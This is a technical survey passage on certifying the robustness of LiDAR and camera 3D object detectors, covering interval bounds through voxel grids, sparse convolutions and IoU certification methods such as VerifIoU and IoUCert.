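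Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, smooth camera detectors. To match boxes across noisy copies of an image, they group the boxes in each copy by class or by location and sort each group. Grouping by class prevents a dog that the detector finds in only some copies from affecting the certificates for the cars. But within a group, an extra box early in the order moves all later boxes down one place. Each certificate applies to a place in the list, so the proof can fail for a row of pedestrians even if the detector finds every one of them in every copy.

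Once the matching is settled, if deterministic certificates for 20 objects all cover the same set S(x), all 20 properties hold together for every x′ in that set. For smoothing, the error probabilities add up, so 20 certificates that each have a 0.1% chance of error are all valid with a probability of at least 98%.

Bounding each output separately can give needlessly loose guarantees when a requirement depends on several outputs together. Suppose a car has to judge the gap between two parked vehicles, and a certificate limits the error at each end of the gap to 20 cm. These limits allow a 40 cm error in the gap, even if every permitted perturbation shifts both ends the same way and leaves the gap unchanged. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) studies a similar problem for networks that locate landmarks on an aeroplane in camera images. It describes the permitted errors of all landmarks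 with one set of linear inequalities and searches for any output the network might produce that violates them. If none exists, the certificate holds. This joint method produced certificates at strict error limits where checking each landmark separately failed.

The summary figure also depends on whether it counts objects or scans. If each scan contains 20 objects, and each object independently has a 95% chance of being certified, all 20 are certified in only 36% of scans. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) counts errors object by object and argues against treating a whole frame as one error, since this hides how many objects the detector found. But giving every object equal weight can hide a failure directly in front of the vehicle. Cheng addresses this by defining a critical area near the vehicle, with strict requirements inside it and only good average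 performance required outside.

### When the right answer moves

All of these properties treat the true box as fixed. This assumption is reasonable for measurement noise, and Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues state it for the noise, brightness and contrast changes in their images, but it fails when the perturbation includes motion. Huang and colleagues certified an IoU above 0.5 in 48% of scenes for CLOCs, another detector that combines LiDAR and a camera, as the distance to the car ahead varied from 10 to 15 m. A 4.5 m car that moves 5 m lengthwise no longer overlaps its old position, so a box that stayed put would have an IoU of zero. With motion, the property becomes IoU(B, G(z)) ≥ t for every permitted z, where z is the car's position, G(z) is its true box there, and B is a reported box for the scan at z.

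Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann give a general definition for tasks with a known symmetry in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*. A task is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the right answer in the same way. The transformations must form a group, so that any two can be combined and each can be undone, as with rotations about the vertical axis. Write g•x for the input x after transformation g, and g⁻¹ for the transformation that undoes g. The prediction f(x) is robust if

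d_out(f(x), g⁻¹•f(g•x′)) ≤ δ

for every g in the group and every x′ with d_in(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d_in and d_out measure differences between inputs and between outputs. For a detector, this means moving the points slightly, rotating the whole scan by any angle, running the detector, rotating its boxes back and comparing them with the original boxes. A rotation of 10° should move a box at 30 m by 5.2 m, and the definition doesn't count that movement as an error.

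The permitted inputs are those within ε of x under a new distance,

min over g of d_in(x, g•x′),

which is whatever difference remains after the best possible alignment. A scan and its rotated copy are at distance zero. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that this is the only distance that ignores the symmetry, never exceeds the original distance and is otherwise as large as possible.

If the model itself is exactly equivariant, then g⁻¹•f(g•x′) equals f(x′), and the condition reduces to ordinary robustness against small changes. An existing certificate then also covers all rotated copies. Smoothing preserves this advantage only if both the noise and the way of combining the outputs respect the symmetry. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction respects it, but taking the median of each coordinate separately, as Chiang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues do for boxes, generally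 does not respect rotations. Center smoothing does respect them. It returns the centre of the smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs. Schuchardt and colleagues used it to certify predicted forces on atoms, which must rotate with the molecule.

The definition leaves open how to choose d_out for lists of boxes with different lengths, which brings back the matching problem. If only the boxes in a corridor ahead matter, the comparison has to rotate the boxes back before selecting those in the corridor, or it may select different objects. The definition also compares the detector with its own original output, so a car that the detector always misses counts as a robust prediction. A certificate must therefore also state that the original output was correct.

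The symmetry is only approximate in practice. A grid-based detector is not exactly equivariant to most rotations, and a 500 m shift would move every object outside the limited area it covers. Restricting the shifts to 1 m doesn't produce a group, since two permitted shifts can add up to more than 1 m. Schuchardt and colleagues treat such restricted sets as a relaxation of their definition. A certificate for a single car turning at a junction still needs the explicit moving box G(z), because the rest of the scan stays where it is and the sensor captures different surfaces of the car.

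When the sensor itself tilts or turns, the correct boxes stay fixed relative to the vehicle, and a certificate should limit how far the predicted boxes can move from them. If the mounting slips by 1° about the vertical axis, the whole scan rotates, and an equivariant detector rotates its boxes to match. That output is perfect under the definition, but the slip hasn't moved the real cars, so a planner that doesn't correct for it will place a car at 50 m about 87 cm to one side of its true position.

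## Bounds through the voxel grid and sparse convolutions

A proof of any of these box properties must propagate the whole perturbation set, such as every scan in which each coordinate of each point moves by up to 1 cm, through every stage from the input scan to the final list of boxes. The first stage is the voxel grid, which assigns points to cells by rounding, and verifiers built for ordinary network layers have no rule for propagating bounds through this step.

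Nobody seems to have published a formal verification of a complete voxel-based LiDAR detector. *LipSSD* (2026) reviews certified object detectors and names only camera-based ones. Formal proofs with LiDAR input exist for small controllers, such as the robot controller in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018). For point clouds, Mu and Ruan's *3DVerifier* (2022) verifies the complete PointNet with its alignment network, but only as a classifier. Bounds for the voxel grid and sparse convolutions therefore have to be derived from the published architectures and the standard interval rules. Unless a source is named, the derivations and estimates below were made this way, and nobody appears to have tested them on a trained detector.

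### Points that can change cell

*BADet* (Qian, Lai and Li, 2022) gives the cell index of a point along one axis as ⌊x/v⌋, where x is the point's coordinate, v is the cell width and the brackets round down to a whole number. With v = 0.16 m, a point at x = 0.159 m has index 0, and moving it 2 mm to x = 0.161 m changes the index to 1.

A point is certain to stay in its cell only if it lies at least 1 cm from every wall. If the points are spread evenly and each coordinate may move by ε, the share that can change cell is

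1 − (1 − 2ε/v₁)(1 − 2ε/v₂)(1 − 2ε/v₃),

with one factor for each axis that the grid divides. Pillars of 0.16 m have two such axes, and the share is 1 − 0.875², or about 23%. For voxels of 0.05 by 0.05 by 0.1 m it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 71%. Detectors that use this finer grid include *CenterNet3D* (2020) and *AEPF*, which runs on SECOND's backbone.

| Grid | Cell size | Share of points that can change cell | Average number of cells within a point's reach |
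|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0.16 × 0.16 m | 23% | 1.27 |
| SECOND, original setting | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 m | 23% | 1.27 |
| *CenterNet3D* on nuScenes | 0.075 × 0.075 × 0.2 m | 52% | 1.76 |
| *CenterNet3D* and *AEPF*, fine grid | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 m | 71% | 2.35 |

Real points are spread unevenly. For example, a flat, level road has a 20% chance of lying within 1 cm of a horizontal voxel boundary in the fine grid, and if it does, every return from the road can move into a different voxel.

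Attack experiments suggest that moving points into different voxels does more damage than the movement itself. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, attacked SECOND by moving each point up to 10 cm in a direction chosen from the network's gradients. The detector retained 98.6% of its mean average precision when they kept every point in its original voxel. It retained 93.8% when they reassigned the moved points to voxels, and only 70.8% when they also reversed the direction of movement. The gradient ignores voxel changes, so an attack that follows it can miss the more harmful direction. With movements of up to 1 cm, the detector still retained 97.7% under the reversed attack. SECOND may therefore be fairly robust to such small movements, but withstanding a gradient attack is weak evidence that a voxel-based detector is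 robust.

### Bounds for one pillar

PointPillars represents each point with nine numbers: its three coordinates, its reflectance, its three offsets from the mean of the pillar's points, and its two horizontal offsets from the pillar's centre. A linear layer, batch normalization (a fixed scaling and shift after training) and ReLU turn these into 64 outputs per point. PointPillars then takes the maximum of each output over the points in the pillar.

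The PointPillars encoder would be easy to bound if no point could move to another pillar. It is a small PointNet that takes at most 100 points per pillar, and its parameters take up 2.2 KiB of the network's 18,784 KiB, according to *Optimisation of the PointPillars network for 3D object detection in point clouds* (Stanisz, Lis and colleagues, 2020). Verifiers already handle larger PointNets, and *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) improves on 3DCertify's max-pooling bounds.

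The network's inputs jump when a point crosses from one pillar into the next. At the boundary, the point's offset from its pillar's centre switches from +8 cm to −8 cm. The mean position of the points in each pillar also changes, which changes the other points' offsets from that mean. Because a pillar covers the full height of the scene, these jumps can be much larger than its width. If a pillar contains only two returns, 2 m apart in height, each is 1 m from their mean. Moving one of them 1 mm sideways into the next pillar can therefore change the other's height offset from 1 m to zero. Zhang, Hou and Yuan also found that these local features make PointPillars less robust to moved points.

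An interval for the pillar's feature can still be sound. Call a point certain if it stays in the pillar under every permitted movement, and doubtful if it may be inside or outside. Let lᵢ and uᵢ be the lowest and highest output that point i can produce when it is in the pillar. The feature F then satisfies

max lᵢ over the certain points ≤ F ≤ max uᵢ over the certain and doubtful points.

If there are no certain points, the pillar may be empty and the lower limit is zero. Computing lᵢ and uᵢ requires limits on the mean. The lowest mean comes from setting every certain point to its lowest value, then adding doubtful points, lowest first, as long as each one reduces the mean. The same procedure with the directions reversed gives the highest mean.

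Suppose a pillar contains three returns at heights of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 m, and the highest is 5 mm from one of the pillar's walls. Suppose also that an output feature measures how far a point lies above the pillar's mean height, with negative values set to zero. In the original scan, the mean is 0.6 m, and the highest return gives a feature value of 0.6.

- If the highest return stays, the mean lies between 0.59 and 0.61 m, and the feature lies between 0.58 and 0.62.
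- If it leaves, the mean falls to between 0.29 and 0.31 m. The return at 0.4 m is now the highest, and the feature lies between 0.08 and 0.12.
- Joining the two cases gives an interval from 0.08 to 0.62.
- A single calculation that doesn't separate the cases allows any mean from 0.29 to 0.61 m and gives an interval from 0 to 0.92.

The last interval is 23 times as wide as the first, and one doubtful return accounts for the whole difference.

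Many voxel detectors use a simpler encoder, which Qian and colleagues describe as averaging the coordinates and reflectances of the points in each voxel. The mean position always lies inside the voxel, so in the fine grid, adding or removing points can shift it by at most 5 cm horizontally and 10 cm vertically. Uncertainty about whether the voxel contains any points is a bigger problem for these detectors. Newer pillar detectors combine features of both designs. According to *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), PillarNext and PillarNest use both maximum and average pooling, followed by sparse convolutions.

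### Limits on the number of points

Detectors often limit how much data the grid holds. Lang and colleagues allow 12,000 pillars with 100 points each and choose at random when there are more. A certificate then has to hold for every possible choice, unless the random seed is fixed. If a pillar could contain m > 100 points, the detector drops at most m − 100 of them. The lower bound on the feature is therefore the (m − 99)th largest lᵢ among the certain points, or zero if there are too few. The certificate must also account for the rows of zeros that the detector adds to pillars with fewer than 100 points. If those rows pass through the encoder, the shift in batch normalization can give them positive outputs, which can affect the maximum.

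SECOND limits the number of voxels, which can make distant parts of a scan affect each other. It goes through the points in order, opens a new voxel whenever a point needs one, and stops when it reaches the limit. If a point early in the list moves into an empty voxel, it could use up the last place, and a pedestrian later in the list would lose a voxel. The simplest remedy is to prove that the limit never takes effect. Lang and colleagues report 6,000 to 9,000 non-empty pillars per scan, so a verifier could count all the pillars that might be non-empty and check that the total is within the limit of 12,000.

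A designer can also remove the limits. *Rethinking Voxelization and Classification for 3D Object Detection* (Murhij, Golodkov and Yudin, 2023) sorts points into pillars without dropping any. Its detector scored 67.9 on the harder Waymo test measure, against 64.0 for the pillar version of CenterPoint. Other changes to the network contributed to the improvement, but the result indicates that a detector can keep every point without losing accuracy. Choosing points by a geometric rule, as in *Real-Time And Robust 3D Object Detection with Roadside LiDARs* (2022), removes the randomness, but the jumps remain because a small movement can change which points the rule selects.

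### Ways to handle cell changes

A point that moves by 1 cm can reach only a few cells, so a verifier could list every assignment of points to cells and bound the network separately for each. Zhou and colleagues therefore go too far in the FreqCert paper when they describe grouping points by position as "analytically intractable". For handwritten digits, *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) rounds pixels to a few values and checks every rounded image that a permitted change could produce. It certifies an estimated 96.43% of the images for changes of up to 0.1, but warns that the method may fail on less orderly data.

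LiDAR points are much less favourable. In a grid of 0.16 m pillars, a pedestrian with 30 evenly spread returns typically has about 180 possible assignments of points to pillars. In the fine voxel grid, the same pedestrian has about a billion possible assignments, and for 100,000 points the number has roughly 30,000 digits. *Case Study* (2019) has the same difficulty verifying a small racing car that steers by LiDAR. Each ray may hit one wall or another, so the work grows exponentially with the number of rays, and the verifier could handle about 40 rays and a network of 250 neurons.

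Taking the union over assignments one cell at a time takes far less computation. The verifier lists the cases for each pillar, as in the example with three returns, and keeps the smallest interval that covers them all. But this loses the constraint that a return missing from one pillar must be in its neighbour, so the intervals also allow the return to be in both or in neither. A proof from these intervals therefore covers scans in which every doubtful point has vanished. For the pedestrian with 30 returns, that leaves about 23 in the pillar grid and only nine in the fine voxel grid. If the detector needs ten returns to find a pedestrian, the proof for the fine voxel grid must fail even if no real 1 cm movement causes a missed detection. The verifier could recover some precision by splitting the problem into cases for the few doubtful points that matter most.

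Larger cells reduce the share of doubtful points, but slowly. Pillars 0.32 m wide would reduce it to 12%, and reaching 5% would require pillars 0.79 m wide, which is wider than a pedestrian. Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested four voxel sizes with movements of up to 10 cm. Under the more damaging of the two attack directions, SECOND kept 70.8% of its precision with voxels 0.05 m wide, 74.2% with 0.1 m, 93.6% with 0.16 m and 89.6% with 0.2 m. Larger voxels seem to help, although Qian and colleagues point out that coarse voxels make it harder to locate objects accurately.

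Soft cells would remove the jumps at the grid itself. A detector could share each point among the four nearest pillars, with weights that fall linearly to zero as the point moves away from a pillar's centre. A 1 cm movement along one axis would then change a weight by at most one sixteenth. Each pillar would have to sum the weighted outputs, because dividing by the total weight would bring back abrupt changes where that total is close to zero. The new encoder would need training from scratch, and each point would occupy up to four pillars. Of the four approaches, soft cells look the most promising for PointPillars, whose backbone uses ordinary convolutions.

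A proof that starts after the voxel grid and allows small changes to the cell features avoids all this work, but it covers the wrong set of perturbations. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, object that giving every empty voxel a small probability of containing an object is unrealistic. The set also leaves out the large feature changes that moving a point by 1 mm can cause.

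### Uncertain occupancy in sparse convolutions

The sparse convolutions in SECOND depend on which cells are occupied as well as on their features. Graham, Engelcke and van der Maaten (2017), in *3D Semantic Segmentation with Submanifold Sparse Convolutional Networks*, call a cell active if it holds data. A regular sparse convolution computes an output wherever the kernel covers at least one active cell, but a submanifold convolution does so only where the central cell is active, which keeps the data sparse. With both kinds of convolution, inactive cells are treated as zero, and batch normalization and ReLU are applied only at active cells.

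When points can change voxel, a cell can be certainly active, certainly inactive or doubtful. In a submanifold layer each cell keeps its status. In a regular sparse layer an output is certainly active if any certainly active cell is in reach, certainly inactive if all the cells in reach are certainly inactive, and doubtful otherwise. The bounds on the features then need two changes:

1. A doubtful input cell may contribute nothing, so the interval for its contribution must include zero.
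2. A doubtful output cell may be inactive, so its interval must include zero after batch normalization and ReLU.

For a voxel that may or may not be active, the verifier should compute the voxel's whole contribution before widening the interval to include zero. Suppose such a voxel has its mean at x = 30 m and y = 29 m, and a filter computes x − y. The voxel contributes 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not, so the correct interval is 0 to 1. A verifier that first widens x to 0 to 30 and y to 0 to 29 gets −29 to 30 instead.

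Even the careful version loses information. If one return may be in either of two neighbouring voxels, and the filter gives both the same weight, the return's total contribution may be exactly 0.5 in either case, but separate intervals from 0 to 0.5 for each voxel allow any total from 0 to 1.

Submanifold layers still have this problem with soft cells. When a voxel becomes active, its own features may be close to zero, but the layer's output there jumps from zero to a value computed from all its active neighbours. Batch normalization adds a further jump, since its shift applies only at active cells. A continuous version would have to scale each cell's output by a weight that reaches zero as the cell becomes inactive.

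The affected region also grows with depth. Graham and colleagues note that a single active cell in a 3D grid becomes 27 after one regular 3 × 3 × 3 convolution and 125 after two. If the original cell was doubtful and had no active neighbours, all 125 are doubtful. Submanifold layers stop this spread of activity, but uncertain values still pass between active neighbours. *CenterNet3D* has ten submanifold blocks and three regular sparse convolutions that each halve the resolution. If two of the submanifold blocks run at full resolution, two at half, three at a quarter and three at an eighth, and each has one 3 × 3 × 3 layer, one doubtful voxel can affect features up to 49 voxels (2.45 m) away. Adding six ordinary 3 × 3 convolutions at an eighth of the resolution, as in BADet, would extend this to 4.85 m.

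In PointPillars, the 16 convolutions of the car network let a pillar affect features even farther away, nearly 12 m in each direction. An area of that size contains about 700 non-empty pillars on average, and the bounds for one predicted box must account for the uncertainty in all of them.

After downsampling, a coarse cell is certain to be active if at least one voxel covered by its kernel is certain to be active. Uncertainty about occupancy therefore tends to disappear on densely scanned surfaces, even as the feature intervals widen. Downsampling helps much less for a distant cyclist with only a few isolated returns.

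The closest formal methods are those for graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (2024) verifies such networks when node features and edges are both uncertain. An active voxel and its neighbours form a similar graph, so the idea could carry over to sparse convolutions. Handling changes to the graph's structure remains difficult even for graph neural networks, and *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) still lists it as future work.

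### Memory and loose bounds

Interval bounds alone don't cause a memory problem. The pillar grid for cars in PointPillars covers 70.4 by 80 m and has 440 × 500 cells with 64 features each, or 14 million numbers. Storing a lower and an upper bound for each in 32-bit precision takes 113 MB, which any modern graphics card can hold. *AEPF*'s voxel grid has 1,600 × 1,408 × 40 cells, about 90 million. With 16 features per cell, storing bounds for every cell would take 11.5 GB, but 100,000 points can reach only about 235,000 voxels, and the bounds for those take 30 MB.

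Tighter methods need a lot of memory because they describe each unit by linear functions of the inputs. The first block of the PointPillars backbone ends with 3.5 million units. Storing two linear functions per unit, each with a coefficient for every one of the 14 million pillar features, would take about 400 TB. Since a unit at this depth depends on only 15 × 15 pillars, a verifier that stores just the relevant coefficients needs about 400 GB. It can also process the units in batches, which saves memory but not computation. The memory requirement rises in the next two blocks because each unit depends on a larger area.

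*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure for camera detectors, stating that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB for a YOLO network with images of 640 by 640 pixels. Such an image contains 1.2 million numbers, so 5,000 GB would hold about a million linear functions of the input. The figure probably refers to methods that store such functions, since plain intervals need only about twice the memory of the network's own values. The input to the PointPillars backbone is more than 11 times as large as the image. The paper adds that existing formal tools for detection handle two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three linear ones.

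Intervals avoid the high memory use but become very wide. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input features computes a weighted sum of 576 numbers. With random starting weights of the usual size, the absolute values of the weights sum to about 27, so input intervals of equal width produce an output interval about 27 times as wide, while the actual features stay at about the same scale. ReLU roughly halves the width of an interval centred on zero. The intervals therefore still grow more than tenfold per layer, which makes a proof through 16 layers hopeless for an ordinarily trained detector.

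Training with interval bounds would have to prevent this growth, as it did for PointNet in experiments by Lorenz and colleagues. *LipSSD* mentions a camera-based runway detector, a modified YOLOv2, that Nirala and Sarkar trained and certified this way on 128 by 128 pixel images. A comparable LiDAR experiment could start with a pillar detector with few layers, no limit on points and a short range.

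### Added and deleted points

Missing and false returns require a perturbation set that limits how many points change instead of how far each one moves. PointCert, by Zhang and colleagues, uses this kind of set.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska made PointNet classify a person as a plant by removing just 32 of 2,048 points. They note that n points allow 2ⁿ − 1 possible removals, and there are about 8 × 10²² ways to remove exactly five of 100,000 points, so a verifier again has to compute bounds rather than check every removal.

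The bounds are simple for a max-pooling encoder that doesn't use offsets from the mean. After at most k deletions from a pillar, the feature is no lower than the (k + 1)th largest output among the pillar's original points, or zero if the pillar had k points or fewer. Deletions can't raise the feature, and additions can't lower it or raise it above U, the highest output that the encoder gives for any position and reflectance in the pillar. An interval calculation over the whole pillar gives a safe upper bound on U. If the encoder does use offsets from the mean, the verifier must first bound how far the added or deleted points can shift that mean.

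The limit of k changes is harder to handle because all the cells share it. If each pillar's interval allows for five deletions, the combined bounds cover scans in which every pillar with up to five points is empty. Allowing one added point in each empty pillar covers scans with more than 200,000 false returns. A better method would find a linear lower bound on the detection score in terms of the pillar features. It would then calculate, for each pillar, how much that bound falls when the pillar loses one point, two points and so on up to k, and use dynamic programming to find the most harmful way to distribute k deletions. Additions work the same way, with empty pillars included. The linear bound must be valid for every scan in the set, so the intervals inside the network would also have to account for the shared limit to stay reasonably narrow.

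## Bounding box coordinates and their overlap with the true box

If a verifier gets usable bounds through the grid and the backbone, it has a range for each number that the box head computes. It must then convert those ranges into bounds on the box coordinates, and those bounds into a lower bound on IoU. Both steps use short formulas, but a loose bound at either step can make the proof fail even when the network's output ranges are tight enough to support it.

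### From raw outputs to a box

The head describes each box relative to an anchor. In VoxelNet, Zhou and Tuzel use one output for each of the seven box numbers. Let xₐ, lₐ and θₐ be the anchor's position, length and yaw (its rotation about the vertical axis), and let dₐ be the diagonal of its footprint. The outputs oₓ, oₗ and o_θ then give

x = xₐ + dₐ·oₓ, l = lₐ·exp(oₗ), θ = θₐ + o_θ.

The other horizontal coordinate works like x, and so does the vertical position, except that the anchor's height replaces the diagonal. Width and height work like length. VoxelNet's anchor for cars is 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide, so its diagonal is 4.2 m. Raising oₓ by 0.01 moves the box by 4.2 cm, and oₗ = 0.143 gives a length of 4.5 m.

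Each formula depends on only one output and increases with it, so the verifier only has to convert the two ends of each range. If oₗ lies between 0.098 and 0.187, the length lies between 4.3 and 4.7 m. But the exponential magnifies loose bounds, so if oₗ can range from −1 to 1, the length can be anywhere from 1.4 to 10.6 m.

The same formulas show how tight the network's bounds must be. Suppose the centre and yaw are exact and each of the three size outputs may be wrong by up to δ in either direction. In the worst case, the box's three dimensions are all too small or all too large, and its IoU is exp(−3δ). Guaranteeing an IoU of 0.7 therefore requires δ to be at most 0.12, which is hard to achieve when interval widths can grow more than tenfold per layer.

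### Why interval arithmetic is loose

Take a true box of 4.5 by 1.8 m, seen from above, and a predicted box with the same centre and heading. The verifier knows that the predicted length is between 4.3 and 4.7 m and the width between 1.7 and 1.9 m. Interval arithmetic bounds each part of the IoU formula separately:

- The true area is 8.10 m².
- The predicted area is between 7.31 and 8.93 m².
- The overlap is between 7.31 and 8.10 m².
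- The lowest IoU is the smallest overlap divided by the largest union, 7.31/(8.10 + 8.93 − 7.31), or 0.75.

No single box produces this result, because the smallest overlap comes from a box of 4.3 by 1.7 m and the largest area from a box of 4.7 by 1.9 m. The true minimum IoU is 7.31/8.10, or 0.90, which the smallest box gives. Combining values from different boxes also gives an upper bound of 1.11, although an IoU can't exceed 1.

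For this car, both lower bounds pass a threshold of 0.7. A pedestrian's box is smaller, so the same error reduces the overlap more. If the true box is 0.6 m square and each predicted side lies between 0.5 and 0.7 m, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.42 on the overlap, while the true minimum is 0.69. Interval arithmetic therefore can't prove that the overlap exceeds a threshold of 0.5, although it does.

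For some simple cases there is a formula for the exact minimum. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) considers a true box of x by y and a predicted box of x₁ by y₁, each of whose dimensions may change by up to ε. If the predicted box is too long and too narrow, and ε is too small to reverse either error, the lowest IoU is

1 / ((x₁ + ε)/x + y/(y₁ − ε) − 1).

For a predicted box of 4.6 by 1.7 m, an error of 5 cm lowers the IoU with the car from 0.925 to 0.89.

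### VerifIoU

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues found a general way to compute the exact minimum IoU for boxes without rotation, which they called IBP IoU in 2024 and later VerifIoU. The method takes a separate range for each of the four sides of the predicted box. Moving any side towards the matching side of the true box never lowers the IoU, wherever the other sides are. The worst box therefore has every side at one end of its range, which leaves 16 boxes to check. The best box has every side as close to the true one as its range allows. If two opposite sides could cross, the method sets the lower bound to zero.

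They tested this on simple networks that output the four coordinates of a single box. One network located a handwritten digit on a black background, and the other located the runway in 256×256-pixel synthetic aerial images of Reykjavík's domestic airport. For each task, they chose 40 images and required an IoU of at least 0.5. They bounded the networks' outputs with several methods, including CROWN, the linear-bound method that α,β-CROWN builds on.

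| Largest change to each runway pixel | Certified with interval arithmetic for IoU | Certified with exact IoU bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |

Both columns use the same CROWN bounds for the network, so the difference comes entirely from the last formula. The exact method also took negligible time compared with bounding the network. But when Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues bounded the network with plain interval propagation, the bounds were too poor for even the exact method to certify any boxes.

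The permitted changes were also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The runway network was least stable when the aircraft was far away and the runway looked small. LiDAR boxes don't have this problem, because a car's box has the same size in metres at every distance, although a distant car returns far fewer points.

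### IoUCert

Anchor-based detectors predict a centre and a size, and converting these to separate ranges for the four sides loses information again. Suppose that the centre of the predicted car may also be wrong by 10 cm lengthwise and 5 cm sideways. The rear end can then be up to 20 cm too far forward, and the front end up to 20 cm too far back. Separate ranges allow both errors at once, and the same happens across the width, so the calculation includes a box of 4.1 by 1.6 m. The head can't produce this box, because the lengths it predicts are at least 4.3 m. The lowest IoU with separate ranges is 0.81, while the true minimum is still 0.90.

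Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, removed this error with a change of variables. They search over the positions of the sides but keep the limits that the head's outputs impose. If z₀ and z₂ are the left and right sides, the limits are

2c_min ≤ z₀ + z₂ ≤ 2c_max and w_min ≤ z₂ − z₀ ≤ w_max,

where c is the centre and w the width. The top and bottom sides have two similar limits. This works because every decoding formula is strictly increasing, so each range of outputs corresponds to exactly one range of centres or widths. The formulas differ between detectors. SSD and YOLOv2 use an exponential for the size, as VoxelNet does, while YOLOv3 uses the square of a sigmoid, which keeps the width below four times the anchor's.

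The permitted pairs (z₀, z₂) form a tilted rectangle. The IoU can reach its extremes only on the edge of this rectangle or where a predicted side lines up with a true one. Between such alignments, the overlap and the union both change at a constant rate along an edge, so their ratio is monotonic. This leaves 13 candidates: the four corners, eight points where an edge meets the line of a true side, and the point where both predicted sides match the true ones. The vertical direction also has 13, giving 169 combinations. The algorithm discards those that violate the limits and computes the IoU of the rest.

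A detector also has many anchors, and a perturbation can change which box scores highest. IoUCert keeps a box as a candidate if the upper bound on its score is at least the largest lower bound of any box. If one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could score highest, so IoUCert keeps both. It drops a third box that scores at most 0.6, because the second always scores higher. The verifier reports success only if every candidate overlaps the true box enough and predicts the right class, and the highest score is certain to reach its threshold.

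When the result is unknown, IoUCert splits the problem into cases and tries again. Brückner and colleagues tested it on 50 images per dataset that the detector already handled correctly. They used runway images for an SSD model with 11.3 million parameters and two versions of YOLOv3-tiny with 8.7 million each. For the YOLOv2 model, which has a much smaller backbone, they used photographs of everyday objects.

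| Detector | Image size | Proved, brightness 0.1 | Proved, brightness 0.3 | Proved, contrast 0.3 | Mean time, brightness 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 128 × 128 | 40 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 731 s |
| YOLOv2 | 52 × 52 | 47 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 24 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 64 × 64 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 20 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 128 × 128 | 50 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 191 s |

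In all the remaining cases in this table, the verifier showed that the property fails, so loose bounds do not explain these results. Unlike the VerifIoU networks, these networks follow well-known detector designs, with anchors and many candidate boxes. But a brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, and a contrast change also depends on a single number. The tests also include motion blur, but not independent noise in each pixel, which would be more like LiDAR points that each move by up to 1 cm.

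The networks also use average pooling where the original designs use max pooling. Average pooling is linear, so a verifier can represent it exactly. Brückner and colleagues trained a YOLOv3-tiny model of each kind on 64 by 64 pixel images, and mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was almost the same (86.6% with average pooling, 86.9% with max pooling). But for a brightness change of 0.3, the verifier proved all 50 cases with average pooling and only 15 with max pooling, timing out on 33 of the others. Average pooling suits the PointPillars encoder less well, because the number of points in a pillar can change and an average depends on that number.

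IoUCert handles images with one object and reduces the output to the highest-scoring box. The paper argues that this simplification loses no generality, but a detector that keeps several boxes might report a second, false one, and the certificate wouldn't exclude it. On a street with many objects, a verifier must also handle overlapping candidate boxes and the step that removes duplicates.

The new IoU bounds were more than 50% tighter than VerifIoU's but barely changed the final results. For SSD with a brightness change of 0.1, mean time fell from 739 to 731 seconds, and the number of cases to examine fell by at most about 14% in any test. Splitting eventually tightens the network's ranges enough for either method to succeed. Exact bounds should matter more for a LiDAR detector, which is so large that repeated splitting would take a lot of computation.

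### The competition benchmark

The YOLOv2 network in these tests comes from the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark had 72 instances in the 2026 edition and a total time limit of six hours, or five minutes per instance on average. α,β-CROWN solved 66 instances, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck 64 each, PyRAT 50 and SuperSimple 8. The tools solved all of these by proof, and none found a counterexample.

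SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that uses CROWN and an optimized version of it but never splits a problem into cases. Its score suggests that most of these proofs depend on splitting, even for images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The benchmark is also easier than IoUCert's task in one respect, because it tests only presence, the weakest of the five box properties, and its description mentions no IoU threshold. Four tools settled all 39 instances of another YOLO benchmark, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples, but only two input numbers vary in that benchmark.

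### Height and yaw

LiDAR boxes add a third dimension and a rotation. Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *IoU Loss for 2D/3D Object Detection*, explain that driving benchmarks assume fairly flat ground, so boxes turn only about the vertical axis. The 3D overlap is then the overlap A of the two footprints multiplied by the overlap h of their height ranges:

IoU = A·h / (V₁ + V₂ − A·h),

where V₁ and V₂ are the volumes of the boxes.

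Height is therefore easy to include. If the car is 1.5 m high and the predicted box is centred at the right height and between 1.4 and 1.6 m high, the lowest IoU in the first example falls from 0.90 to 0.84. IoUCert's argument extends directly to boxes without rotation. The top and bottom faces have 13 candidates, which gives 13³ = 2,197 combinations in all.

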